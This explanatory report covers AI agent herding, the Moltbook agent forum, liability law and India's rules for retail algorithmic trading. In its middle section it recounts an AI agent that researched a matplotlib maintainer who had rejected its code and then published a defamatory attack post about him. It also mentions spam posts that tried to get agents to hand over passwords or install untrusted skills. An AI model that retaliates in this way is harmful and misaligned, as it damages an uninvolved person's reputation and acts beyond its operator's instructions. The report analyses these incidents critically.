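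Agents that reason alike cause trouble when an event prompts them all at once. A flaw in shared software can sit unnoticed for months until an attacker finds it and chooses when to exploit it. But a software flaw is easier to fix than a shared misjudgement. In early February, MITRE recorded a flaw that let an attacker take over an agent if its owner opened a malicious link. Every copy of the affected versions had the flaw, and one update could fix it for everyone who installed the update. If agents all misjudge a company's prospects, everyone may miss the mistake until the share price has fallen back.

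### Moltbook, a forum for agents

On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where OpenClaw agents post, comment and vote. It seemed well suited to feedback loops because agents read and answered one another around the clock.

Moltbook also shows how a single file can direct many agents. Once an owner installs Moltbook as a skill, her agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that an edit to the checklist on 5 February changed the interval between downloads from a few hours to 30 minutes. Owners didn't have to approve the change or even know about it.

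Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only 184,909 agents, about 12% of those registered, had posted or commented by early October. Activity peaked at around 124,000 agents a week during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

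Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded instead that nearly every agent had its own human owner, because the agents' profiles linked to 106,916 accounts on the social network X and almost none of those accounts had two agents. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description. The two figures also cover different groups, since most registered agents never posted anything. It would be unwise to treat the 185,000 active agents as independent participants, or as the considered choices of 185,000 people.

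*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to use the timing of posts to separate agents acting alone from those that people were prompting. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt one at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, so a score of 0 means perfectly regular posting. Of 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 36.8% scored above 1 and looked human-prompted, and 36.7% were unclear.

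Moltbook went offline for 44 hours from 31 January, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents that posted irregularly made up 87.7% of those that returned in the first six hours, which fits the idea that people were actively running them. Li also traced six stories that had made Moltbook famous, such as agents founding a religion. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with agents that posted irregularly, one was mixed, and two had too little history to judge.

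However, irregular timing is weak evidence of a human. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active in March and found that 99 posted irregularly, often in bursts with less than a second between actions. They took the bursts as proof of automation, since no person types that fast. Some of Li's "human-prompted" agents may therefore have been scripts. A script that posts that fast probably isn't calling a language model for each post, so it isn't an AI agent in the usual sense.

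Moltbook's own filter marked 10% of posts as spam up to 9 March, but the true share was much higher. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the main community held 63.4% of all posts, and that 64.1% of those were automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens, which works out to about 41% of all posts on the site. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in an earlier sample.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful. Most of these were manipulative in tone, a category the researchers say may be too broad. Only 1.48% were plainly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or persuade agents to install untrusted skills. Two spam campaigns reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. A few people could therefore expose thousands of agents to their instructions, though the study didn't measure how many agents followed them.

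The agents mostly didn't amplify one another's reactions, because they hardly conversed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of agents that started threads never returned to them, and in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of the links between pairs of agents went both ways, compared with 22% or more on human networks. De Marzo and colleagues found somewhat deeper threads among those with at least 25 comments, but even there the median depth was three replies. Li estimated that the influence of a human prompt halved in less than one step down a conversation. A panic among trading agents would instead need each round of reactions to be at least as strong as the last.

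Moltbook posts that got early votes rose in the feed and drew more comments, as on human forums, which created some feedback. The absence of stronger feedback loops is only mildly reassuring, because agents on Moltbook had nothing at stake, and trading agents can affect one another through prices without conversing.

Changes to the instruction files had more visible effects:

| Change in 2026 | What followed |
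|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on what new agents could do in their first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on the first day fell 88% |
| 14 February: ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83% |
| 25 February: puzzles to verify posts, and looser rules on following others | Posts rose 160%, and the share marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March: new checklist, with advice not to post just because time had passed | Posts fell 48% |

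These are simple before-and-after comparisons on a site whose traffic was fluctuating widely. After the cryptocurrency ban, for example, cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that other posts fell by about 79%. Most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts therefore had little to do with the ban, though their share did fall to 15% later in the month.

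Still, the pattern helps separate two sources of similarity. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posting volume shifted when the files changed, while the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same. They attribute the shifts in volume to shared instructions and the constant tone and vocabulary to the models. General advice also had less effect than an explicit step. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but comment votes rose only after voting was added to the checklist, and then only from 4.4% of comments to 4.8%.

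### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make it faster. Willison (2026) noted that the change answered a request the project had labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh saw that the account was an AI agent and rejected the change, because the project requires contributions to come from people.

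The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February. According to extracts in the database, the agent accused him of prejudice and of rejecting the code because he felt threatened, and blamed his decision on "insecurity, plain and simple". The post also contained factual errors. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

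At first nobody knew whose agent it was. Shambaugh publicly asked OpenClaw users to check whether it was theirs, and with a reader's help he assembled a log of its activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out a person sending it an instruction before the attack.

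About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog The Shamblog, reports the operator's account. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to answer them itself without asking. After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running for six more days.

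The operator also published the agent's "soul" file, the plain-English description of its character that OpenClaw loads at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down if it was right and not to be an asshole. Both the operator and the agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. It contained nothing like the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

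Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The first explanation seems most likely, given the speed of the work and the style of the writing. But most of the evidence about the operator's role comes from the operator, who had good reason to play it down.

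That evidence is now hard to check. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the machine the agent ran on, and with it any record of their conversations. We know there was an operator only because that person decided to say so. Shambaugh found some clues to the person's identity but chose not to publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

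In an article on the incident, a reporter at the news site Ars Technica mistakenly published AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never said. Readers knew who was responsible, the site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised by name. But the risk to a person's reputation can't keep an agent in check if nobody can connect the agent to that person, as The Shamblog points out. Shambaugh called for rules that would make agents traceable and their operators liable.

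### Who could be made to pay?

The user is the obvious candidate to answer for an agent, because they gave it its goal, accounts and freedom. Reed and colleagues note that people aren't automatically liable for whatever their human agents or machines do. Liability depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took. Rathbun's operator might struggle on both points, because they gave the agent a blog, a quarrelsome character and orders not to ask before replying.

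The EU's AI Act would add little here. It places duties on "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, but excludes people whose use is personal and non-professional. The exclusion is sensible, since few people could run a compliance programme for everyday tasks such as sorting e-mail. It also means that a hobbyist with a powerful agent has none of a deployer's duties, though she can still be sued under ordinary law for defamation or carelessness.

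Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If that law applied to Rathbun's operator, "I did not instruct it" would not be enough of a defense. But the law creates no new right to sue, and the victim would still need to identify someone to sue. The operator could also still argue that the attack was unforeseeable or wasn't defamatory.

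Sometimes the person whose computer runs an agent never chose to run it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that installed OpenClaw on thousands of systems without their owners' consent. Holding those owners responsible for what the agents did would be unreasonable.

**The program's author.** The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It will apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. In complicated cases, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

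However, the directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. This protects volunteers, many of whom would stop publishing code without the exemption. A company that built OpenClaw into a product it sold could be liable for defects in OpenClaw's code, but someone who downloaded the free version might have no manufacturer to claim compensation from.

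The directive also excludes damage to reputation and purely financial loss. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so the woman whose agent deleted her e-mails could have a claim if she had bought the product from a company.

**The model's developer.** A company whose model wrote the attack on Shambaugh might reasonably have to explain why a mildly provocative character description was enough to produce it. But the operator had used several models, and now that the machine is gone, it may be impossible to tell which one wrote the post. If the model ran on the operator's own computer, its developer would have no record of the conversation. AB 316 applies to developers as well as users, but the victim would still have to show that a particular developer's model caused the harm.

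GitHub hosted the agent's account, and American law generally protects websites from liability for what others post on them. A platform has a weaker claim to that protection when it writes the agents' instructions itself. If Moltbook's checklist had told agents to do something harmful, the company couldn't have blamed its users for the text. ClawHub falls in between, since outsiders write the skills but its operators decide how to screen and display them.

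Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This works quite well for a single incident. In Rathbun's case, it would put most of the responsibility on the operator, the only one who could see all the agent's work and stop it. This approach still depends on someone being able to find the operator. India has brokers tag automated orders so that exchanges can trace them, but blog posts have no such tags.

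### When thousands of agents cause one loss

Suppose an online post falsely says that an animal shelter is giving away pedigree puppies. Within a minute, 20,000 agents visit the shelter's website to reserve one for their owners. The site crashes for a day, and the shelter loses $40,000 in donations.

Each agent's share of the loss is $2, far less than the cost of finding its owner. Asking about a puppy is lawful. And any one owner can truthfully say that the site would have crashed even without her agent's visit, which weakens the shelter's case because courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway.

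The new laws handle such a loss much less well than one with a single source:

| Harm | Product Liability Directive | AB 316 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its owner's private e-mails | Can apply if a company supplied defective software | Stops the company blaming the agent's autonomy |
| An agent publishes a false attack on someone | Doesn't cover reputation | Stops an identified operator blaming the agent's autonomy |
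| 20,000 agents crash the shelter's website | Doesn't cover lost donations, and only individuals can claim | Removes a defence that the owners don't need |

The AI Act wouldn't help the shelter either, because owners looking for a pet are not deployers. Investors who lost money after thousands of agents bought the same small stock would have the same trouble, since their loss is purely financial and every purchase was lawful.

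Courts have occasionally dealt with harm from many sources. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been injured by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy and couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. A court could in theory divide a loss among model developers in the same way. But those manufacturers had all sold the same dangerous drug, whereas the shelter would have to show that trying to reserve a puppy meant something was wrong with the model.

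The shelter's chances of recovering the $40,000 would be better if the agents had something identifiable in common. If they all came in the same minute because one company's default schedule sent them, or because a single harmful skill redirected them, the shelter could pursue the company or the skill's author for the whole amount. If 20,000 separately configured agents had read the same post and drawn the same conclusion, the shelter could try to find whoever wrote the post. If it couldn't, it would probably have to bear the loss itself.

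## India's rules for automated trading by retail investors

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh stayed anonymous, but staying anonymous would be much harder for the operator of an agent that trades shares in India. Since April 2026, every Indian broker has had to follow rules meant to make automated orders traceable to the customer behind them. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, wrote the rules for simpler trading programs. They don't mention AI, but they apply to most AI agents because they cover almost any software that customers use to send orders.

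### Why SEBI acted

SEBI issued its first guidelines on algorithmic trading, in which software generates the orders, in 2012. Retail investors later began trading this way through their brokers' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send orders to the broker. Some wrote their own programs, and others bought ready-made strategies from companies that SEBI didn't regulate. *NSE Issues New Compliance Standards for Retail Algo Trading from August 2025*, a guide from the broker 5paisa, says that rapid growth without oversight raised concerns about misuse and risk to the whole market.

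If a retired teacher buys an automated trading strategy from an unlicensed seller and loses half her savings, the regulator has no licence to revoke, and the broker can say that it only carried out the orders.

SEBI first asked for views in its *Consultation Paper on Algorithmic Trading by Retail Investors* (2021). It published draft rules in December 2024 and the final circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), on 4 February 2025. The circular describes automated trading as useful and notes growing demand for it. SEBI wanted to let retail investors trade this way while making brokers and exchanges responsible for managing the risks.

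### How an order reaches the exchange

A customer who wants to use her own program needs a key from her broker and a static IP address (an internet address that doesn't change). The broker accepts orders only if the key and address match. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) set the details in May 2025. According to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, customers can switch to a new address at most once a week, only family members can share one, and the broker must log every program out each day.

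A retail investor doesn't have to register her trading program unless it sends more than ten orders per second to one exchange. Above that speed, she must register it through her broker and get approval again whenever she changes its logic. The broker has to monitor the speed and reject orders above the limit from unregistered programs. Zerodha, an Indian broker that offers an API, explains in *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular* (2025) that strategies a broker or software company offers to customers need registration at any speed.

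Each order also carries a code showing where it came from. Under NSE's *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading"* (2025), the code starts with twelve 1s if the order was typed into a broker's website, twelve 3s if it was typed into a mobile app, and twelve 4s if it came from the customer's own software. In the last case, the thirteenth digit must mark the order as automated. Each registered strategy also has its own identifier, and a software company's strategy can keep the same one at every broker. Unregistered programs share a generic identifier.

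If the strategy comes from a software company, the broker is responsible for it. SEBI treats the company as acting on the broker's behalf, so the broker must check the company beforehand and handle all customer complaints. The company also needs the exchange's approval. By contrast, Robinhood disclaims responsibility for the outside agents that its American customers connect.

The company's strategy has to run on the broker's servers, while customers run their own programs themselves. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) says that a customer with her own program bears its profits and losses, and the broker is responsible for risk controls. Zerodha describes brokers as "fully liable for all orders", including those from customers' own programs. That probably means a broker answers to the exchange if an order breaks the rules, but does not have to compensate a customer whose program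 picked a bad share.

The exchange tests registered strategies, monitors automated orders and can use a "kill switch" to stop all orders with a particular identifier. It also bans automated market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, so every automated order must state the worst price the customer will accept. Kotak Neo's *NSE's New Retail Algo Trading Rules*, another broker's guide, adds that exchanges may bar unregistered programs from trading some securities. An exchange could use this to protect shares in very small companies, where herding does the most damage.

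### Eight months late

The rules were due to start on 1 August 2025, but NSE published its detailed procedures only on 22 July. A week later, SEBI moved the start to 1 October. Most brokers still weren't ready, so SEBI (2025) replaced the single date with a series of deadlines:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Brokers with working systems start following the rules |
| 31 October 2025 | Other brokers have applied to register their API product and at least one strategy |
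| 30 November 2025 | Those brokers have registered the product and a few strategies |
| 3 January 2026 | They have taken part in at least one practice trading session |
| 5 January 2026 | Brokers that missed a deadline can't accept new retail customers for API trading |
| 1 April 2026 | The rules apply to every broker |

### Where an AI agent fits

SEBI divides strategies into "white box" strategies, where the user can see the rules and reproduce the results, and "black box" strategies, where the rules are hidden from the user. A white box strategy might be to buy a share whenever its price rises above its 50-day average. A company selling a black box strategy must register with SEBI as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the strategy, and register the strategy again if its logic changes.

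An AI agent seems to be a black box. Its owner can read her instructions, but she can't see how the model turns them into an order, and the same instructions may produce a different order another time.

It's harder to tell when an agent's logic has changed. Google's update to one Gemini model changed what shopping agents bought, even though their instructions stayed the same. If a model update counts as new logic, a company selling a trading agent would have to register it again after every update. If it doesn't, the agent could start trading quite differently under its old approval.

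The requirement to run strategies on the broker's servers is also awkward for AI agents. NSE says the requirement protects the broker's control over risk and the confidentiality of data. But many agents send each question to a model on an AI company's servers, so the agent's software could run on the broker's servers while its decisions were made elsewhere. The rules don't specify whether that is acceptable.

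The duties for black-box algorithms apply to companies that provide strategies to others. An investor who connects her own agent has no such provider, so nobody has to write a research report, even though she may understand the agent's decisions no better than a paying customer would. SEBI describes investors with their own programs as "tech-savvy" people using "programming knowledge", but that description hardly fits someone who gives an agent an instruction such as "look for bargains".

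The treatment therefore depends on how a customer uses AI. These are the most likely readings of rules that SEBI wrote for other software:

| Use of AI | How the rules probably treat it | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests a share, and the customer types the order into her broker's app | Manual order | None |
| A chatbot writes a trading program, and the customer runs it | Customer's own program | Only above ten orders per second |
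| The customer's agent decides what to buy and sends the orders | Customer's own program | Only above ten orders per second |
| A software company sells the customer a trading agent | Provider's black box | Always |
| A broker builds an agent into its app | Broker's strategy | Always |

NSE counts every order that arrives through a customer's API as automated, so an agent's order would carry the automated code even if its owner had approved it first. But when many people follow the same chatbot's advice and place their orders by hand, the order codes don't show that the chatbot was involved.

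The last row would be hard to apply to a product like Robinhood's. In *SEBIs consultation paper on algo trading* (2024), Zerodha read the draft rules as requiring brokers to ensure that customers ran the same strategies the exchange had registered. If customers can tell an agent to do almost anything in ordinary English, it isn't clear what the broker would register.

### Four orders a day

Suppose Meera, a pharmacist in Pune with no training in trading, connects an AI agent to her brokerage account. The agent runs on her laptop and sends about four orders a day.

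Meera needs a key and a static IP address, and she must log in securely each day. Her agent can't use market orders, and its orders carry the code that marks them as automated. Her broker has to apply its risk controls and check the agent's speed. She doesn't have to register the agent, show anyone its instructions or join the monthly practice sessions that brokers and software companies must attend. If the agent loses money by following her instructions badly, she bears the loss.

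These duties seem reasonable for one person with a small account. A full review of every hobbyist's program would cost a lot and prevent little harm. The speed limit would stop some serious accidents, such as a fault that makes an agent send the same order hundreds of times a second.

Now suppose 100,000 people have agents like Meera's, at several brokers. A worrying report about a small company comes out overnight, the agents misread it in the same way, and each sends one sell order during the first ten minutes of trading. Together they send about 167 orders per second, but none of them has to register, because each could send 6,000 orders in those ten minutes without registering. A trader whose program sends 11 orders in one second and then nothing all day would have to register.

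As with the $3 stock in the Robinhood example, small orders from that many agents could swamp normal trading in the company's shares and push the price down. The ban on market orders might slow the fall, because an order to sell at 95 rupees or more won't go through at 80. But an agent can set a very low limit if it prioritizes selling quickly or if its owner has told it to sell at any price.

The kill switch would also be hard to use. The agents share a generic identifier with every other unregistered program, so stopping all orders under it would also stop programs that were buying the shares when the market needed buyers. NSE could instead ask brokers to block particular customers, but it would have to identify the right ones within minutes.

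The codes would still let NSE count the automated sell orders as they arrived and see that retail software was causing much of the selling. Brokers would know which customers had sent the orders and could ask them what software they used, although the codes don't identify the underlying model.

If the 100,000 customers had instead subscribed to one company's registered agent, its identifier would be the same at every broker. NSE could then see all their orders together, stop them with one decision, and know which company to call. The rules are therefore much better suited to people who share a product than to people who separately build agents on the same model.

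### Objections from brokers, sellers and traders

Brokers mostly objected to the work required and the timetable. In a 2024 post, Zerodha accepted that the draft rules would suit individuals with their own programs, but noted that brokers would have to build systems to run other companies' strategies. Brokers and software companies then asked for more time, and SEBI extended the deadline twice.

Some brokers welcomed the rules. Tejas Khoday, writing for the broker FYERS, said they were about "structure", not restriction. Zerodha cut the price of its market data service from 2,000 to 500 rupees a month because clearer rules had reduced its regulatory risk. The lower price may bring more people into automated trading, which would make any herding among them matter more.

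Traders complained more about static addresses. In comments on Zerodha's article, one said that two large internet companies wouldn't provide one to a home customer, and another thought that renting a cloud server was excessive for a small hobbyist. Zerodha replied that only software that places orders needs a static address, and that switching to another exchange wouldn't avoid the requirement, which came from SEBI. The requirement survived and is an obstacle for non-experts. It might keep some of them from running an agent they can't supervise, but anyone who can arrange a static address can meet it without understanding the risks.

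Another trader asked why people who had worked hard on a fast strategy should have to reveal it to NSE. Zerodha answered that institutions already did so and that NSE had to keep strategies confidential. In its circular, SEBI had also told exchanges to protect strategies through measures such as encrypted submissions and non-disclosure agreements.

Traders won one change to the standards. The first version appeared to require customers to run even their own programs on a broker's servers. Zerodha told its customers that this would be revised, and NSE later confirmed that customers could run their own programs at home.

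One person asked Zerodha how to connect an AI agent built with the LangChain toolkit, and whether any rules applied to servers using the Model Context Protocol. Zerodha answered many of the other questions but not these.

### Evidence since the rules took effect

The rules are in use. In October 2026, Bajaj Broking launched a platform where customers can build their own strategies or choose ready-made ones registered with an exchange (Bajaj Broking, 2026). Registration makes a ready-made strategy easier to trace, but SEBI's circular doesn't limit how many customers can use the same one.

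NSE is still adjusting its requirements for customers who use their own programs. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that the exchange had tightened its rules on static IP access.

It's much less clear whether investors are safer. A SEBI study found that the number of individuals trading derivatives, such as options, fell 18% to 8.75 million in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *Active derivatives traders fall 18% in FY26 to 8.75 million* (2026). Their average loss rose 2.4%, to about 117,000 rupees. The study can't show whether the rules worked, because it covers people trading by hand as well as by program, and the year ended the day before the rules applied to every broker.

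Better evidence may already exist, because exchanges have had to report to SEBI on algorithmic trading's share of turnover, action against faulty programs and customers' complaints. In its 2026 *Consultation Paper on Draft Circular for Trading Software and Technology*, SEBI proposed that exchanges publish this information on their websites and stop sending it to SEBI. Outsiders could then see whether faulty programs were becoming more common. They couldn't see whether AI agents were herding unless the exchanges also reported how often automated retail orders were mostly to buy or mostly to sell.

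SEBI is preparing separate guidelines on AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Governance* (Malik, 2026), SEBI proposed in a June 2025 consultation that regulated firms be solely liable for the AI they use, even if another company supplied it. In October 2026, SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that the guidelines would include kill switches and human oversight, and that SEBI was considering a "sandbox" for testing AI tools under controlled conditions (IANS, *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms*, 2026).

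The guidelines were still unfinished in mid-November. IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026) describes planned rules on disclosure and a requirement that people supervise critical decisions. The guidelines would apply to brokers and other market participants, so they should cover an agent that a broker builds into its app. Meera isn't a regulated firm, so the agent on her laptop would probably fall outside them unless SEBI made her broker responsible for checking it.

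## Where safeguards should sit

India's rules put most duties on brokers, exchanges and companies that sell trading programs, and few on people like Meera. Whether that is the best arrangement depends on what each party can see and stop, and whether it has a reason to act. The earlier cases give some guidance. India's rules are safeguards, so they aren't in the table, which lists episodes in which something went wrong.

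| Case, and who acted | Source of similarity | Speed | Feedback | Who was harmed | Who could have stopped it | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood app, 2018–20 (people) | One stock list, plus shared news | Hours | Possible; rushes often recurred the next day | Late buyers | Robinhood, by changing the list | Nobody |
| GameStop, 2021 (people) | Forum posts and news | Days | Strong | Late buyers and short sellers | Brokers, and some did | Nobody for the surge itself |
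| Chilean pensions (people) | One adviser's e-mails | A day for prices, days for savers | Savers hurried to beat a queue | Subscribers and other fund members | The adviser | The adviser, through a fine and a new law |
| ChatGPT outages (people advised by AI) | One chatbot | Minutes to hours | Not measured | Unclear | OpenAI | Nobody |
| Laboratory traders and shoppers (agents alone) | Shared models and shared inputs | Immediate | Depended on the experiment | Nobody | The researchers | Not applicable |
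| Robinhood's agents, 2026 (agents, with or without approval) | Few models, common data, defaults | Possibly under a minute | Not measured | No known victims of herding | Robinhood | Customers, under its terms for outside agents |
| OpenClaw (agents, with unclear human involvement) | Default settings, add-ons, one checklist | Minutes to hours | Weak on Moltbook | Owners, and Scott Shambaugh | Owners, and whoever wrote the shared files | Hardly anyone |

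Only the three oldest cases clearly show crowds moving real prices, and those crowds were human. A safeguard against herding by AI agents is therefore still a precaution.

In the three cases where prices moved, one careful person could protect only herself. A Robinhood customer who ignored the Top Mover list saved her own money, but the other buyers still pushed up the price. The companies that sent the common signal could easily have done more. Robinhood could have shown different customers different stocks, and Felices y Forrados could have e-mailed its subscribers in batches. But neither had much reason to, because Robinhood earned more when customers traded, and a firm that sells advice on timing can hardly tell half its subscribers to wait.

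Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the risk to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how agents are distributed, connected and governed. The features that matter include how much the agents differ, how closely their decisions are tied to execution, and how well supervisors can see what they do. The argument is conceptual, and Gong doesn't test most of it, but it is useful because it identifies several things to change besides the model.

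### 30,000 orders to sell

Suppose brokers' customers have a total of 150,000 agents, about the number of accounts Robinhood reported in September. If a false report about a company appears and a fifth of the agents each sell $500 of its shares, that makes 30,000 orders worth $15 million.

The company's shares normally trade $50 million a day, or about $128,000 a minute over the 390 minutes of a US trading day. If the $15 million of orders all arrive within five minutes, they add $3 million a minute, about 23 times normal volume. Spread over two hours, they would add $125,000 a minute, about equal to normal volume. Orders spread evenly over T minutes add 117/T times normal volume, because $15 million is 30% of a day's trading, or 117 minutes' worth.

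We compare four safeguards. For approval, we assume 80% of owners say yes, with their answers spread evenly over three hours. For the second model, we assume half the agents use it and none of those agents makes the mistake.

| Safeguard | Amount sold | Added volume, as a multiple of normal | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 million in 5 minutes | 23 | Poor prices for most sellers |
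| Halve each order | $7.5 million in 5 minutes | 12 | Owners keep half of what they wanted to sell |
| Random delay of up to two hours | $15 million in 2 hours | 1 | An average wait of one hour |
| Approval by the user | $12 million in 3 hours | 0.5 | Attention, and missed trades for people who are busy |
| A second model | $7.5 million in 5 minutes | 12 | Perhaps a worse model for half of them |

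Approval looks best mainly because of the assumption about timing, but people may answer an alarming message quickly. If half the approvals came in the first ten minutes, the added volume in those minutes would be nearly five times normal.

The figure for the second model is also optimistic, because it assumes that model's agents never make the mistake. If they were half as likely to make it as the first model's agents, total sales would be $11.25 million, about 18 times normal volume. The forecasting study found a correlation of 0.40 between errors on different models, which suggests that the two models are likely to share some mistakes.

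How far the price would fall depends on how quickly buyers appear, so we can't work it out from the multiples. Few people can check a report and decide to buy within five minutes, but many can in two hours.

A delay can also prevent some of the mistaken sales. Suppose the company denies the report after 20 minutes. Without a delay, all 30,000 agents have already sold. With a random delay of up to two hours, about 5,000 have sold, and the other 25,000 can still cancel, but only if they check the news again before selling. If their orders are already final and waiting in a queue, all 30,000 agents still sell within the two hours.

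The strongest argument against a delay is that the report might be true. Suppose the price falls steadily by 6% over the two hours because the company is in trouble. On a sale worth $500 at the starting price, the average seller gets 3% less, or $15, and the unluckiest gets $30 less. The average seller wouldn't necessarily have done better without the delay, because most people in a five-minute rush don't get the starting price either, but the people at the front of the rush do, and the delay takes that chance away from them.

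Combining safeguards shortens the wait. With half the agents on a second model that doesn't share the error, a random delay of up to 30 minutes would cut the added volume to about twice normal, with an average wait of 15 minutes. A broker could also apply the delay only when agents are crowding into the same trade, so that most orders go through immediately.

### Solar panels and car chargers

Electricity grids have already had to handle large numbers of identical household devices. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises slightly when generators supply more power than people use. Germany's technical rules once required small solar power systems to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The inverter, which converts the panels' current for the grid, did this automatically.

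The setting made sense for a single roof, because disconnecting removed a little surplus power. But by about 2011 so many roofs had panels that a rise to 50.2 hertz on a sunny day could have switched off several gigawatts at once. Grid operators in continental Europe kept about three gigawatts in reserve for a sudden loss. A small surplus could have become a serious shortage almost immediately, even with every inverter working as intended.

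From 2012, Germany had grid operators refit more than 300,000 of the larger solar power systems to disconnect at different frequencies or reduce their output gradually. Electricity customers paid for the work through their bills. Varying the settings before installation would have been much cheaper.

Britain acted earlier with electric car chargers. Many drivers set their cars to charge when cheap overnight electricity begins, so thousands of chargers could start in the same second. Since June 2022, new home and workplace chargers have had to wait a random time before starting, up to ten minutes by default. Drivers can skip the wait. The rule applies to the companies that sell chargers, so drivers don't need to know anything about the grid.

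A default that tells every trading agent to sell after a 5% fall resembles the German setting. The British remedy best suits routine tasks, such as buying an index fund on payday or reviewing a portfolio each morning, because it hardly matters whether these happen at 9:30 or 9:40. It's less suitable for selling in a falling market, where a ten-minute delay can be expensive. Ten minutes also wouldn't be enough in the example above, because the added volume would still be about 12 times normal.

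Brokers could therefore give every scheduled task a random start time and reserve longer delays for crowded trades. As with the chargers, an owner who wants to sell immediately should be able to place the order herself. Some people would still herd, but they would at least have to notice the news and decide to act.

### What users can do

The owner of an agent can turn it off, and she knows things that nobody else in the chain does, such as whether she needs the money for rent next month. But she sees only her own account, so a $500 sale looks the same to her whether she is the only seller or one of 30,000. She also has little reason to protect the market from the effects of many agents selling at once, though she has good reason to avoid losing her own money.

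Asking her to approve everything is impractical. An agent that proposes four trades a day would send her about 1,000 requests a year, and she would soon stop reading them. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that relying on a person to check every action was "unlikely to be realistic".

Customer approval might still work for a few unusual trades. A broker could require it when an order is much larger than the customer's usual ones, or when the agent tries to buy a very small company's shares for the first time. The broker could say in the request what is unusual, which a non-expert could judge without knowing how to value a company.

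Telling her in the request that thousands of other agents are selling the same stock would be useful, but it could make her hurry to sell before they do. Chilean savers had the same incentive to act first when they expected a queue. A broker could avoid this by publishing its rules for crowded trades in advance and keeping the live counts private.

A spending cap requires less attention from the user because it works even while she is asleep. It limits her losses and proportionally reduces the size of any rush. But its effect on the market shrinks as more people use agents. Doubling the number of agents from 150,000 to 300,000, for example, cancels the benefit of halving either each agent's chance of trading too much money or the amount it can trade.

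Some companies would prefer to leave most of the responsibility with users. The American bank Wells Fargo has told customers they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). This gives customers a reason to be careful, but it weakens the bank's reason to add safeguards. It may also be hard to apply fairly. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

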